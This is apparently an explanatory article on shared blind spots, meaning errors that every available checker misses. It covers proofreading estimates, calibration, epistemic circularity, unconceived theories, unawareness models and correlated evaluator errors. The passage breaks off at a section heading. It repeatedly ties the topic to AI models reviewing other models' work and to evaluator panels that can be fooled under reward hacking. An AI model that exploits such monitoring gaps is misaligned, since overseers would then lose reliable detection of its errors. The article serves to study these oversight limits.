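# Can anyone detect an error that every available checker misses?

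## What a shared blind spot is, and why checking again does not reveal it

A shared blind spot is a class of errors that every available checker misses. A checker is any person, test, instrument, program or AI model used to detect errors, such as a proofreader, a referee at a scientific journal, a smoke detector or the tests programmers run before releasing software. Repeated checking usually works because different checkers miss different errors, so the next one has a fair chance of catching what the last one missed. When they all miss the same error, their results agree, just as they would if the work were sound. Demographers, software engineers, statisticians and philosophers of science have encountered this problem, mostly under different names, and have asked whether anyone in a group with a shared blind spot could discover that something is wrong.

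The question now matters for AI because models check the work of similar models on a large scale. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing research may make more correlated errors than human researchers because they share training, which would leave mistakes in safety research undetected.

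Two checkers make independent errors when a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. How much this matters depends on the joint miss rate, the share of cases on which all the checkers are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out a small case. One checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.05). If the better checker's errors all fall among the worse one's, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, though neither checker has become any less accurate. Between these two values the general formula is

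joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. A fairly mild correlation of 0.3 already gives about 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

The joint miss rate also limits how accurate a group can be when it pools its verdicts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote, or any rule for choosing whose answer to trust, must pick one of the answers given. If all of them are wrong, the pick is wrong too, so accuracy can never exceed one minus the joint miss rate.

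Measuring that rate requires knowing which cases are errors, and the checkers' own verdicts cannot establish this. It requires an anchor, a source of right answers outside the set of checkers. Deliberately planted defects can serve as an anchor, and so can records that an office kept for some other reason. Past failures are a common anchor. The Next Web reports that, in a retrospective analysis at Anthropic, the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers know about those bugs because something broke. The analysis leaves out bugs that give wrong results without ever causing an incident, so the one-third figure is little evidence of how well the reviewer would catch them.

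### Two reviewers and a hundred defects that neither can see

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, separately check the same computer program. Both find the same 40 defects. A also finds 20 that B misses, and B finds 10 that A misses.

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds it** | 40 | 20 |
| **A misses it** | 10 | ? |

The cell with the question mark is the one that matters, and filling it takes an assumption. B found 50 defects in all, and A found 40 of those, or 80%. If A's errors are independent of B's, A should do equally well on the defects that B missed. The 20 that A found there are then 80% of 25, which leaves 5 that neither found. In general:

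missed by both ≈ (A only × B only) / both = 20 × 10 / 40 = 5.

That puts the total at 75. The mathematician George Pólya published the estimate in 1976 as a problem about proofreaders, but he was not the first. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes an editorial that traces it to a 1949 article by Deming and Chandra Sekar, and adds that demographers use it to estimate events such as births and deaths. Biologists count wild animals in a similar way, by catching them twice. El Emam and Laitenberger describe its use in software engineering, where a high estimate of remaining defects is a reason to inspect the program again.

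The estimate depends on an assumption that Weisstein states openly in *Proofreading Mistakes*, that the fraction of all mistakes that A finds equals the fraction of B's finds that A also finds. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the estimate is good under suitable conditions. In his model, readers attend to each position in a text independently of each other and with a fixed probability. As the number of errors grows, the share of readings in which the estimate falls within any chosen percentage of the truth approaches 100%. The fixed probability matters as much as the independence. It means that each reader is as likely to notice one error as any other, and Klazar takes that chance to be above zero.

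Suppose the program also has 100 defects that neither reviewer can perceive, perhaps because it rounds sums of money in 100 places by an incorrect rule that A and B both learned from the same textbook. A still finds 60 defects, B still finds 50, they still have 40 in common, and the formula still gives 5 as the number that both miss. The true number is 105. The estimated joint miss rate is 5 out of 75, about 7%, but the true rate is 105 out of 175, or 60%. The table would be the same whether there were no such defects or a thousand. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable, meaning that it cannot be determined from this sort of data, however much one collects.

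Checking again helps with the original 5. A and B overlooked those by bad luck, and if both read again with the same skill, they would miss each one with a probability of 1/5 × 1/3, leaving a third of a defect on average. All of the 100 would remain. Adding ten more reviewers who learned from the same textbook would narrow the margin of error around the estimated total of 75, but the estimate would still be wrong.

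The overlap between A and B looks suspicious only to someone who already knows about all 175 defects. A finds 34% of them and B finds 29%, so independent errors would have produced about 17 common finds instead of the actual 40. Anyone who doesn't know the 175 can't make this comparison, and would expect 40 common finds from two competent reviewers.

### Eddington's net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave a well-known illustration of the same difficulty in lectures in 1938. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, Eddington (1939) imagines an ichthyologist, a scientist who studies fish, who looks through the catch from a net and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller ones, which the net cannot catch. The ichthyologist replies that anything "uncatchable by my net" lies outside the science of fish, and that the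 onlooker is either guessing or claiming knowledge that nobody can verify.

In Eddington's version, the ichthyologist has a point, because the onlooker, whom Eddington calls a metaphysician, has no small fish to show. A more tactful onlooker then suggests examining the net. Measuring the mesh would have yielded the two-inch rule without any fishing. Eddington did not treat the rule as a mistake, because his interest was in physics, and he thought some physical laws could be derived by studying the human senses and intellect. The rule was true of catchable creatures, and fishmongers could use it. It becomes an error when someone reads it as a statement about all the creatures in the sea.

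If there were only one boat, a second boat with a finer net could quickly test the rule that small fish do not exist. But suppose a whole fleet goes out with nets from the same workshop, all with a two-inch mesh. Every crew confirms the rule. The crews can swap fishing grounds, repeat the hauls in winter and pool their figures, and the evidence for the rule will look overwhelming by the ordinary standards of sampling. These checks guard against bad luck and local oddities, but they cannot show whether small fish are slipping through the mesh.

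The tactful onlooker's proposal to measure the net still works after the change, because a ruler does not share the net's blind spot. Measuring the mesh shows that a one-inch fish would escape, but not whether any such fish exist. It also helps that the relevant property of a net is obvious. With a human reviewer or a language model, somebody would first have to work out which feature of the checker determines what it misses.

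### Whether a better checker exists

Strictly speaking, an error falls in a shared blind spot only if every available checker would miss it. If a fishing fleet catches no small fish because it left a finer net in the harbor, it has no shared blind spot, since that net would have caught them. The crew may have left it behind because it is expensive or slow to haul, or because nobody thought it was necessary, and they can fix the problem by using it.

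The problem is harder when the only alternative checker is partly independent of those in use. Suppose a third reviewer, C, learned from a different textbook but remembers it badly, and notices 80% of the ordinary defects and one in twenty of the rounding errors. C reports 65 defects, of which 9 are new: 4 ordinary ones that A and B overlooked, and 5 rounding errors. The earlier estimate left only 5 defects to find, so the 9 new ones show that it was too low, and the 5 rounding errors among them suggest a kind of defect that A and B both miss. But C's report does not reveal how many such defects there are. Treating A and B as a single reviewer and applying the formula again, with 56 common finds, 14 that C missed and 9 that only C made, gives an estimate of about 2 defects still missing and about 81 in total, whereas the true total is 175.

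In the worst case, no available checker is even partly independent. Further checking then reveals nothing, and the only options left are to look for an anchor or build a new kind of checker. People can rarely tell that they are in this situation. If C had found nothing new, that result would have been equally consistent with the program having no rounding errors and with C having read the same textbook as the others.

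C's report also shows that a team can know what kind of defect it is missing without knowing how many. After C, the team has five examples of the hidden class but a badly wrong idea of its size. The United States census has the opposite problem, because statisticians can estimate how many people both checks miss but have no examples of them. *The future of census coverage surveys* (Wachter, 2008) describes how statisticians check a census with a follow-up survey and the same four-cell table, with people in place of defects. People who are hard to count are also hard to survey, so Wachter adds a "fifth cell" for those whom both miss beyond what the product formula allows for. The survey contains no trace of them, so the evidence comes from an anchor, a separate national estimate that demographers assemble from birth and death registers, Medicare enrollments and some guesswork about immigration.

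For 1990 that estimate exceeded the census by 4.7 million people. The survey, after corrections for its own processing errors, accounted for 1.7 million of them, which leaves about 3 million whom both missed. The accuracy of that figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The outside records also indicate roughly who was missing. By Wachter's figures, they included about 5.6% of African-American men and about 1% of African-American women. Nobody could calculate where these people lived, and there was only circumstantial evidence that they were spread unevenly across the regions. The officials therefore knew roughly how many people were missing but could not add them to the count of any particular state.

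### How an indirect signal counts as evidence

Often there is no anchor and no C, and people have at most an indirect signal, which is an observation that makes a shared blind spot more likely without showing which error it hides. Such a signal is usually weighed by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if a shared blind spot exists divided by its probability if none does. Multiplying the earlier odds of a shared blind spot by this ratio gives the new odds. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the same ratio to define strength of evidence, and notes that other measures would require other definitions.

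In the program example, with invented numbers, the manager thinks before release that there is a 10% chance that A and B share a serious blind spot, which is odds of 1 to 9. In the first month, customers complain more than usual. The manager judges that this would happen 60% of the time with a blind spot and 20% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to 25%. That might justify paying for an outside review, though the manager still wouldn't know where the reviewer should look. If complaints had not risen, the corresponding probabilities would have been 40% and 80%, a ratio of one half, and the chance of a blind spot would have fallen to about 5%.

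The table of 40, 20 and 10 has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, because A and B were equally likely to produce it with or without the rounding errors. Another reviewer from the same school who finds nothing new also leaves the odds unchanged. Two indirect signals with a ratio of 3 each would bring the manager to even odds, provided they are independent. They would not be independent if the same angry customer wrote in twice.

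The 60% is the weak point in the manager's calculation. The manager can reasonably estimate the 20% from experience with other programs whose defects eventually came to light, but the 60% requires a guess about how a flaw that nobody has described would behave. If that flaw never affects a customer, complaints are no more likely with it than without it, and the ratio drops back to one.

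## Philosophical arguments about testing a method with no outside standard

The manager in the program example could at least wait for customers to complain. Philosophers have worked more on a harder case, in which people can test a method only by using it again or by using another that may share its flaw. They have asked whether a method can provide evidence of its own reliability, and how much belief to reserve for possibilities nobody has thought of. Nineteenth-century physicists faced this situation when they tried to find out which thermometers were accurate without a true temperature to compare them with.

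### Evidence that a source provides about itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was like asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar would give the same answer. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the same problem for the senses. Suppose one person reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and another wants to check. The second person could look or use a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photograph. A very advanced science of ecology might allow someone to infer that a goldfinch had to be there, but scientists would have developed it from observations. Every such check relies on the senses at some point, however many instruments it uses.

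One argument that the senses are reliable uses their track record. Each premise describes a belief based on the senses, such as that there is a tree ahead, and whether it was true. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs are true, induction supports the conclusion that the senses are reliable. Unlike an ordinary circular argument, this one doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but people can accept those premises only by trusting their senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

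He nevertheless holds that such an argument can justify its conclusion. On his view, someone who seems to see a tree has good enough reason to believe it is there, provided nothing counts against it, and doesn't first need to prove that eyesight works. The argument's premises are then justified before its conclusion and can support it. This is an externalist position, on which whether people know something can depend on facts they have never verified, such as whether their eyes work well. Externalists point out that anyone who demands a proof of reliability first must also demand one for whatever that proof relied on, and so on without end.

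In 2000, Jonathan Vogel objected to the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. He imagined a driver named Roxanne whose gas gauge is reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. She sees that it reads "full," believes that the tank is full, and concludes from these two beliefs that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers from the gauge's flawless record that it is reliable. On the view Vogel criticized, each step is justified, even though she has never checked the tank independently, such as with a dipstick. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

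The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes how Stewart Cohen extended the objection to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. All such theories allow Roxanne's reasoning. Blocking it means requiring people to know first that the source is reliable, which leads to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To know that a source is reliable, people must know that some of its information is true, but to know that, they must already know that some source is reliable. According to the encyclopedia, there is no completely satisfactory solution.

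It is easier to explain Roxanne's mistake than to state a rule that forbids it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls her procedure a no-lose investigation, because she can foresee that nothing in it will count against the gauge. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to recount his conquests truthfully if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear love stories either way, so the likelihood ratio, in the terms used for the two reviewers' table, is one. He learns nothing, even if every story is true.

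In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that Roxanne had no right to believe any of the gauge's readings, including the first full tank. Her mistake came before she used the gauge to check itself, and he sees nothing especially wrong with using a doubtful source that way. If he is right, she also should not use the gauge to plan a journey until she has some independent reason to trust it.

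A source's own outputs can show that it is unreliable if they contradict each other. Alvin Goldman argued that if eyesight erred at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. Similarly, a driver would suspect a fuel gauge that swung between full and empty while the car was parked, but not one that always read a quarter of a tank too high, at least until the car ran out of fuel. Looking for contradictions among an AI model's answers can likewise expose erratic errors but not consistent ones.

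The externalist reply answers the charge that nobody knows anything without a proof of reliability, but it is much less useful to someone choosing between sources. Alston later conceded that the same defense is available for crystal-ball gazing, because if the practice is reliable, its own track record can show that it is. Once there is a definite reason to doubt a source, further evidence from that source cannot remove the doubt.

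### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in physics. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with heavy aluminum bars, which were supposed to vibrate slightly as a wave passed. Other groups built similar detectors and saw nothing convincing. Physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were arriving before they could decide who had the better detector, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* summarizes his view as being that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedures can break the circle.

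The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration gave physicists a better way to break it. They gave the bars electrostatic pulses of known energy and checked whether the apparatus registered them. A detector can fail this test, and running it requires no knowledge of gravitational waves. But the test is reliable only if a bar responds to a pulse in the same way as it would to a gravitational wave. On a web page at Cardiff University, Collins writes that Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting electrostatic calibration. He could also have rejected calibrations that used the pull of nearby moving masses, on the grounds that these are not waves from a distant source.

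Franklin has the stronger argument on sensitivity. Calibration replaced a question that nobody could answer directly with a narrower one about how a metal bar responds to a small force, for which there was plenty of other evidence. Weber's claims also had a problem that could be found without calibration. He reported an excess of matching signals between his detector and another group's, but the two recordings were actually about four hours apart because of a time-zone mistake. By 1975 most physicists had rejected his claims. The gravitational waves that far more sensitive instruments first recorded in 2015 were much too weak for his bars to detect.

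At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists calibrate and measure by closely linked procedures during the same experiment. The article on the collider argues that Franklin's side must therefore stop insisting that calibration be independent of the outcome. It also argues that Collins's regress does not follow, because his account of how calibration relates to measurement is too crude.

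### Theories that nobody has thought of

Calibration works when people can produce the signal that the detector might miss, but they cannot produce a theory that nobody has thought of. Scientists often support a theory by listing the available explanations and ruling out all the others, which philosophers call eliminative inference. This inference fails if the true explanation was never on the list.

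In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists working on fundamental theories have often failed to think of later theories that the evidence of the day would have supported about as well as their own. One of his main cases is heredity. Darwin proposed that all parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin did not seriously consider that parent and child might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford finds this pattern repeatedly and infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Older arguments against trusting science pointed out that many successful theories had proved false, whereas Stanford's concerns how well scientists search for theories.

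Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the criticism that Darwin's failure to think of something does not show that science as a whole failed, because a rival theory that one scientist misses may occur to a colleague. Ruhmkorff finds two replies to this criticism inadequate. He adds that Stanford gives no evidence that currently accepted theories are likely to have plausible rivals that nobody has conceived. Peter Godfrey-Smith had made the related point in 2008 that scientific communities are now far larger than in Darwin's day and share information much faster.

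Stanford (2019), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, grants that scientific communities have grown, but argues that professional training, peer review and very large projects have made science more conservative about theory. For example, a physicist who needs a committee to approve a grant has good reason to stay close to what the committee already believes.

Both sides can be partly right, because they are talking about different failures. A thousand scientists will think of many things that any one of them would have missed by chance, but adding more scientists helps much less if they all learned what counts as a sensible theory from the same few textbooks. Stanford's evidence is also limited to cases in which somebody eventually thought of the missing theory. These cases show that whole communities can overlook a good theory for decades, but we can't tell from them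 how many such theories are still missing, or whether the rate in nineteenth-century biology applies to any particular field today.

### The catch-all hypothesis

One way to allow for missing theories is to assign some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that every available theory is false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* takes this idea from a 1970 paper by the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony and uses it to describe elimination as a matter of degree. Evidence lowers the probability of some of the listed theories, and the probability they lose moves to the other listed theories and the catch-all.

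The difficulty appears in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. For a theory T with one known rival R and a catch-all C, the probability of T after an observation E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T)P(T) / [P(E | T)P(T) + P(E | R)P(R) + P(E | C)P(C)].

The last term requires two numbers that nobody has. P(C) is the probability, before the observation, that one of the theories nobody has listed is true. P(E | C) is the probability of E if one of them is true, but nobody can derive predictions from a theory that hasn't been stated. Suppose T starts out twice as probable as R, and E has a probability of 80% if T is true and 10% if R is true. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two missing numbers.

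| Starting probability of the catch-all | Probability of T if the catch-all rules E out | Probability of T if the catch-all makes E certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 79% |
| 50% | 94% | 34% |

In all four cases, T ends up sixteen times as probable as R. The evidence settles which of the two known theories is better, but not whether either is true.

The statistician George Barnard raised the basic objection in a 1962 discussion with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. Barnard said that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Shimony's answer was to reserve a fair amount of probability for the catch-all, which covers every theory not yet listed, and to take a new theory's share from it. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?*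 (1992), objected that each new theory would then start with a lower probability than the last. If the catch-all begins with 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the fifth gets about 0.3%, only because it was proposed later. History might suggest a better figure for the reserve, but somebody would still have to decide which episodes to count.

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines why it can be a mistake to leave out the catch-all, which covers theories nobody has thought of, even when it seems very improbable. Suppose the known rivals of a theory have a combined probability of 30% and give some observation a 0.1% chance. The catch-all has a probability of only 1%, but would make the observation certain. Leaving it out lowers the probability that the theory is false only from 31% to 30%. But it lowers the chance of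 the observation if the theory is false from about 3.3% to 0.1%, an error by a factor of 33. Leaving out the catch-all matters most for observations that all the known theories make very improbable.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a long and unsuccessful search for rivals can, under certain conditions, be a reason to make the catch-all smaller. Scientists do not know how many satisfactory alternatives a theory has. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and a search is more likely to find nothing. A failed search therefore makes it more likely that there are few alternatives, and so more likely that the theory is right.

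How much a failed search for rivals supports a theory depends on how likely the searchers were to find any that existed. Suppose a theory has a 90% chance of being true if it has no serious rivals and a 10% chance if it has several, and there is a 20% chance that it has none. Its overall probability is then 26%. If scientists would miss every rival half the time when several exist, a failed search raises this to 37%. If they would miss them all 95% of the time, it rises only to about 27%. If the searchers share a blind spot that covers all the rivals, they were bound to find nothing, so the probability stays at 26%.

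The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives is unrelated to how hard the scientific problem is. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption. Tushar Menon raised a more damaging objection, that the argument has a significant effect only under implausible starting assumptions about how many alternatives there are. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary assumptions are plausible in a research field with a record of success. That reply is reasonable for a field whose predictions have often come true in experiments, but not for one whose successes consist mainly of approval from its own members, because a shared blind spot would produce the same approval.

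### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

People often have good reason to believe that there is an error they cannot find. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that it contains a mistake somewhere, because readers have corrected the author's earlier books. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems rational. Treating the beliefs as probabilities largely removes the puzzle. If a book makes 200 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the author can be confident in each claim and still expect at least one error.

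This humility is based on the letters from readers, which include only mistakes that somebody eventually caught, as do the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents. The author's estimate therefore leaves out any errors that the readers also make.

Economists have run into difficulty in describing such a person mathematically. Their standard model starts from a list of all possible states of the world, and someone knows a fact if it holds in every state that they consider possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this leaves no room for ordinary unawareness. They set three conditions:

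1. People who are unaware of something do not know it, and do not know that they do not know it.
2. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of some particular thing.
3. People who are unaware of something are also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof is short. Suppose Ann is unaware of some fact E. By the third condition, she is unaware of her own unawareness of E. By the first, applied to that unawareness, she does not know that she does not know about it. But by the second condition, "Ann does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every possible state. The standard model usually includes a rule called necessitation, by which people know whatever is true in every state. So Ann does know it, which is a contradiction. If U stands for "is unaware of", K for "knows" and Ω for the set of all states, the argument is

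U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅,

and there is no state in which Ann is unaware of anything. Dropping necessitation does not rescue the model if people still know the consequences of what they know. Someone who is unaware of one thing then knows nothing at all. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) sums up the result as a choice between being fully aware and fully unaware.

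The theorem limits one kind of model, and there are several ways around it. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the result to necessitation and proposes a revised version of that assumption. The revision is sensible because a statement can be true in every state and still involve a concept that Ann lacks. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) goes further and argues that the original proof does not establish what economists thought it did. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason why the standard model cannot represent two of them. Other economists use several lists of states, written in poorer and richer vocabularies, so that Ann can reason correctly within a vocabulary that has no word for what she is missing.

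Ann can still suspect that there is something she has not thought of, though the second condition prevents her from knowing what it is. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, model people who expect to discover consequences that they cannot now imagine. They give conditions under which people's choices reveal their beliefs about how likely such a discovery is and how good or bad it would be. A company that keeps money in reserve for kinds of accident missing from its list of risks is acting on such beliefs. But the conditions require only that a company's choices be consistent with each other, so two companies could both meet them even if one put the chance of an unimagined accident at 1% and the other at 40%.

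### Thermometers without a true temperature

Early makers of thermometers marked the level of the liquid in ice and in boiling water, and divided the distance between into equal steps. With different liquids this gives different temperatures. Lecture notes from NYU on the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) reproduce some of the figures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
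| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

At most one column can be right, but the table does not show which. The equal steps on a thermometer are correct only if its liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. Testing that would require plotting the liquid's volume against the true temperature, which the thermometer was supposed to supply. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law, because the measurement depends on a law that nobody can check without already having the measurement.

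Eighteenth-century experimenters tried to solve this by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and seeing which thermometer read 50. The mercury thermometer came closest. But the mixture is at 50 degrees only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. That was another assumption about heat, which nobody could test without a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to do without such assumptions. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a standard that Chang calls comparability. If a situation has a single temperature, two instruments that show different values cannot both be right. Regnault therefore varied details that should not have mattered. He made mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass, and at high temperatures they disagreed because each glass expanded differently.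 He filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and they still agreed closely. He rejected mercury as a standard for precise work and kept air.

This test can rule out a type of thermometer, but a type that passes may still be wrong. A hundred identical water thermometers would agree perfectly, and all would show 26 degrees where mercury shows 50. Regnault's test was more demanding because he deliberately looked for variations that would make his instruments disagree. According to further notes from NYU, however, he never established that air expands evenly, and he compared his instruments only up to about 340 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that he could always have varied another detail. At some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

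There was even less evidence to rely on at the higher temperatures of pottery kilns and furnaces. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, had measured these temperatures by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, including the time a hot object took to cool, and got much lower figures. According to the NYU notes, each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. But the critics were right that Wedgwood's figures were far too high. Agreement between cooling times and the expansion of air is better evidence than agreement between two pieces of clay, because it is harder to think of one flaw that would distort both measurements by the same amount. The agreement would still be misleading if the critics had adjusted one method to fit the other.

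Chang calls the way thermometry improved "epistemic iteration". In an episode of The HPS Podcast, the hosts describe it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that starting point. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted early instruments because the liquid generally rose when things felt hotter, and then came to trust the instruments over their hands. Numbered scales followed, and then comparisons like Regnault's. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Physicists then used that definition to calculate corrections to the air thermometer. These were small, so Regnault's choice turned out to be a good one, though his own tests could not have shown it.

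Each stage relied on the one before for its justification and then corrected it. A correction needed some disagreement to start from. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, which is a good reason to prefer it to touch. If both hands had always felt the same wrong warmth, this test would have given no reason to doubt them.

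## Proofs of what agreement between checkers cannot show

Regnault could compare thermometers only with other thermometers, so he had no way to find an error that distorted all their readings equally. Statisticians can prove that the same limit applies to any group of checkers, and the proofs rest on the idea of identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the question is whether people could work out the quantity they wanted if they knew the exact probability of everything they could observe. Under the strict definition, a quantity is identifiable if two different values of it never lead to the same probabilities.

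You can prove that a quantity is unidentifiable by describing two situations that differ in that quantity but look the same. The program with no rounding errors and the program with a hundred were one such pair. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how to construct a pair for any panel of checkers that gives scores. Suppose three checkers give a long answer 8, 7 and 9 points, and a short answer 6, 5 and 7. The long answer might deserve 8 and the short one 6, or both might deserve 7, with every checker adding a point for length and taking one off for brevity. The scores are the same in both cases, so the checkers also disagree by the same amount.

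Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and the checker's error. Adding some amount to each answer's quality and subtracting it from every checker's error on that answer leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that scores alone are not enough to identify an error that all the checkers share and that varies from answer to answer. Finding it requires an anchor or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

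### What averaging removes

Averaging scores usually helps, because errors that differ between checkers partly cancel out. Suppose each of k checkers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Adding the k variances to the k(k − 1) covariances and dividing by k² gives

variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the errors are uncorrelated, this shrinks toward zero as more checkers join. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². The panel is as accurate as a smaller number of independent checkers, which is

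k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies this formula to the lasting biases of people or AI models that evaluate the same candidates, as on a hiring panel. Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators, and a thousand would still count as only 1.1. The random variation in the twelve evaluators' average score from one occasion to the next, however, falls to 0.29 of a single member's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased, and an employer could easily mistake the steadiness for accuracy. The figure of 1.1 also covers only biases that vary between evaluators, so it overstates how well the panel removes bias when every evaluator has the same preference, which averaging does not reduce at all.

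Using the formula requires knowing ρ, the correlation between the checkers' errors, which can't be calculated without the right scores. The amount of disagreement is no substitute. In an invented example, two panels have four checkers each. On the first panel, the checkers share no errors, and each checker's own errors have a variance of 4. On the second, each checker's own errors have a variance of only 0.4, but all four share an error with a variance of 4.

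| | Average disagreement within the panel | Variance of the error in the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| **First panel** | 3 | 1 |
| **Second panel** | 0.3 | 4.1 |

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between a checker's score and the panel's average. Disagreement in the second panel is a tenth of that in the first, but the second panel's average has about four times the error variance, so someone who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

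### Three checkers and the limits of comparing pairs

People who do have right answers can measure how often two checkers fail together, but they cannot judge a group of three or more by the correlations between its pairs. Chen proves that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have different joint miss rates.

The proof uses three checkers, A, B and C, each of which is wrong half the time. Every pair is independent, so any two are both wrong in a quarter of cases. The table gives three sets of probabilities that fit this description. The first and last are Chen's, and in the middle one all three checkers are fully independent.

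| Who is wrong | First group | Full independence | Last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In every column, the rows in which A is wrong add up to 1/2, and the rows in which A and B are both wrong add up to 1/4. The same is true of the other checkers and pairs. Yet the joint miss rate is 0 in the first group, 1/8 under full independence and 1/4 in the last group. In the first group, C is wrong exactly when one of A and B is wrong and the other is right. In the last group, C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Someone who compares C with only A or only B will find no connection, because it appears only when all three are compared.

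A shared blind spot creates this problem in practice. Chen models it as a share of questions, π, on which every checker fails, while on the remaining questions each one fails independently with probability α. With m checkers, the joint miss rate is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose every checker fails on 5% of questions (π), and each fails independently on 10% of the rest (α). Two checkers then both fail on 5.95% of questions and ten all fail on 5.00%, so adding eight checkers lowers that rate by less than one percentage point. A common way to estimate the rate for larger groups from pairs of checkers assumes that a single hidden factor, such as a question's difficulty, follows a bell curve and raises or lowers every checker's chance of error. Chen fits this model to the same pairwise correlation and gets the right rate for two checkers, but the predicted rate falls toward zero as the group grows,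 while the true rate never goes below 5%.

The remedy is simple for anyone with right answers, who can count the cases in which every checker was wrong and ignore the correlations.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

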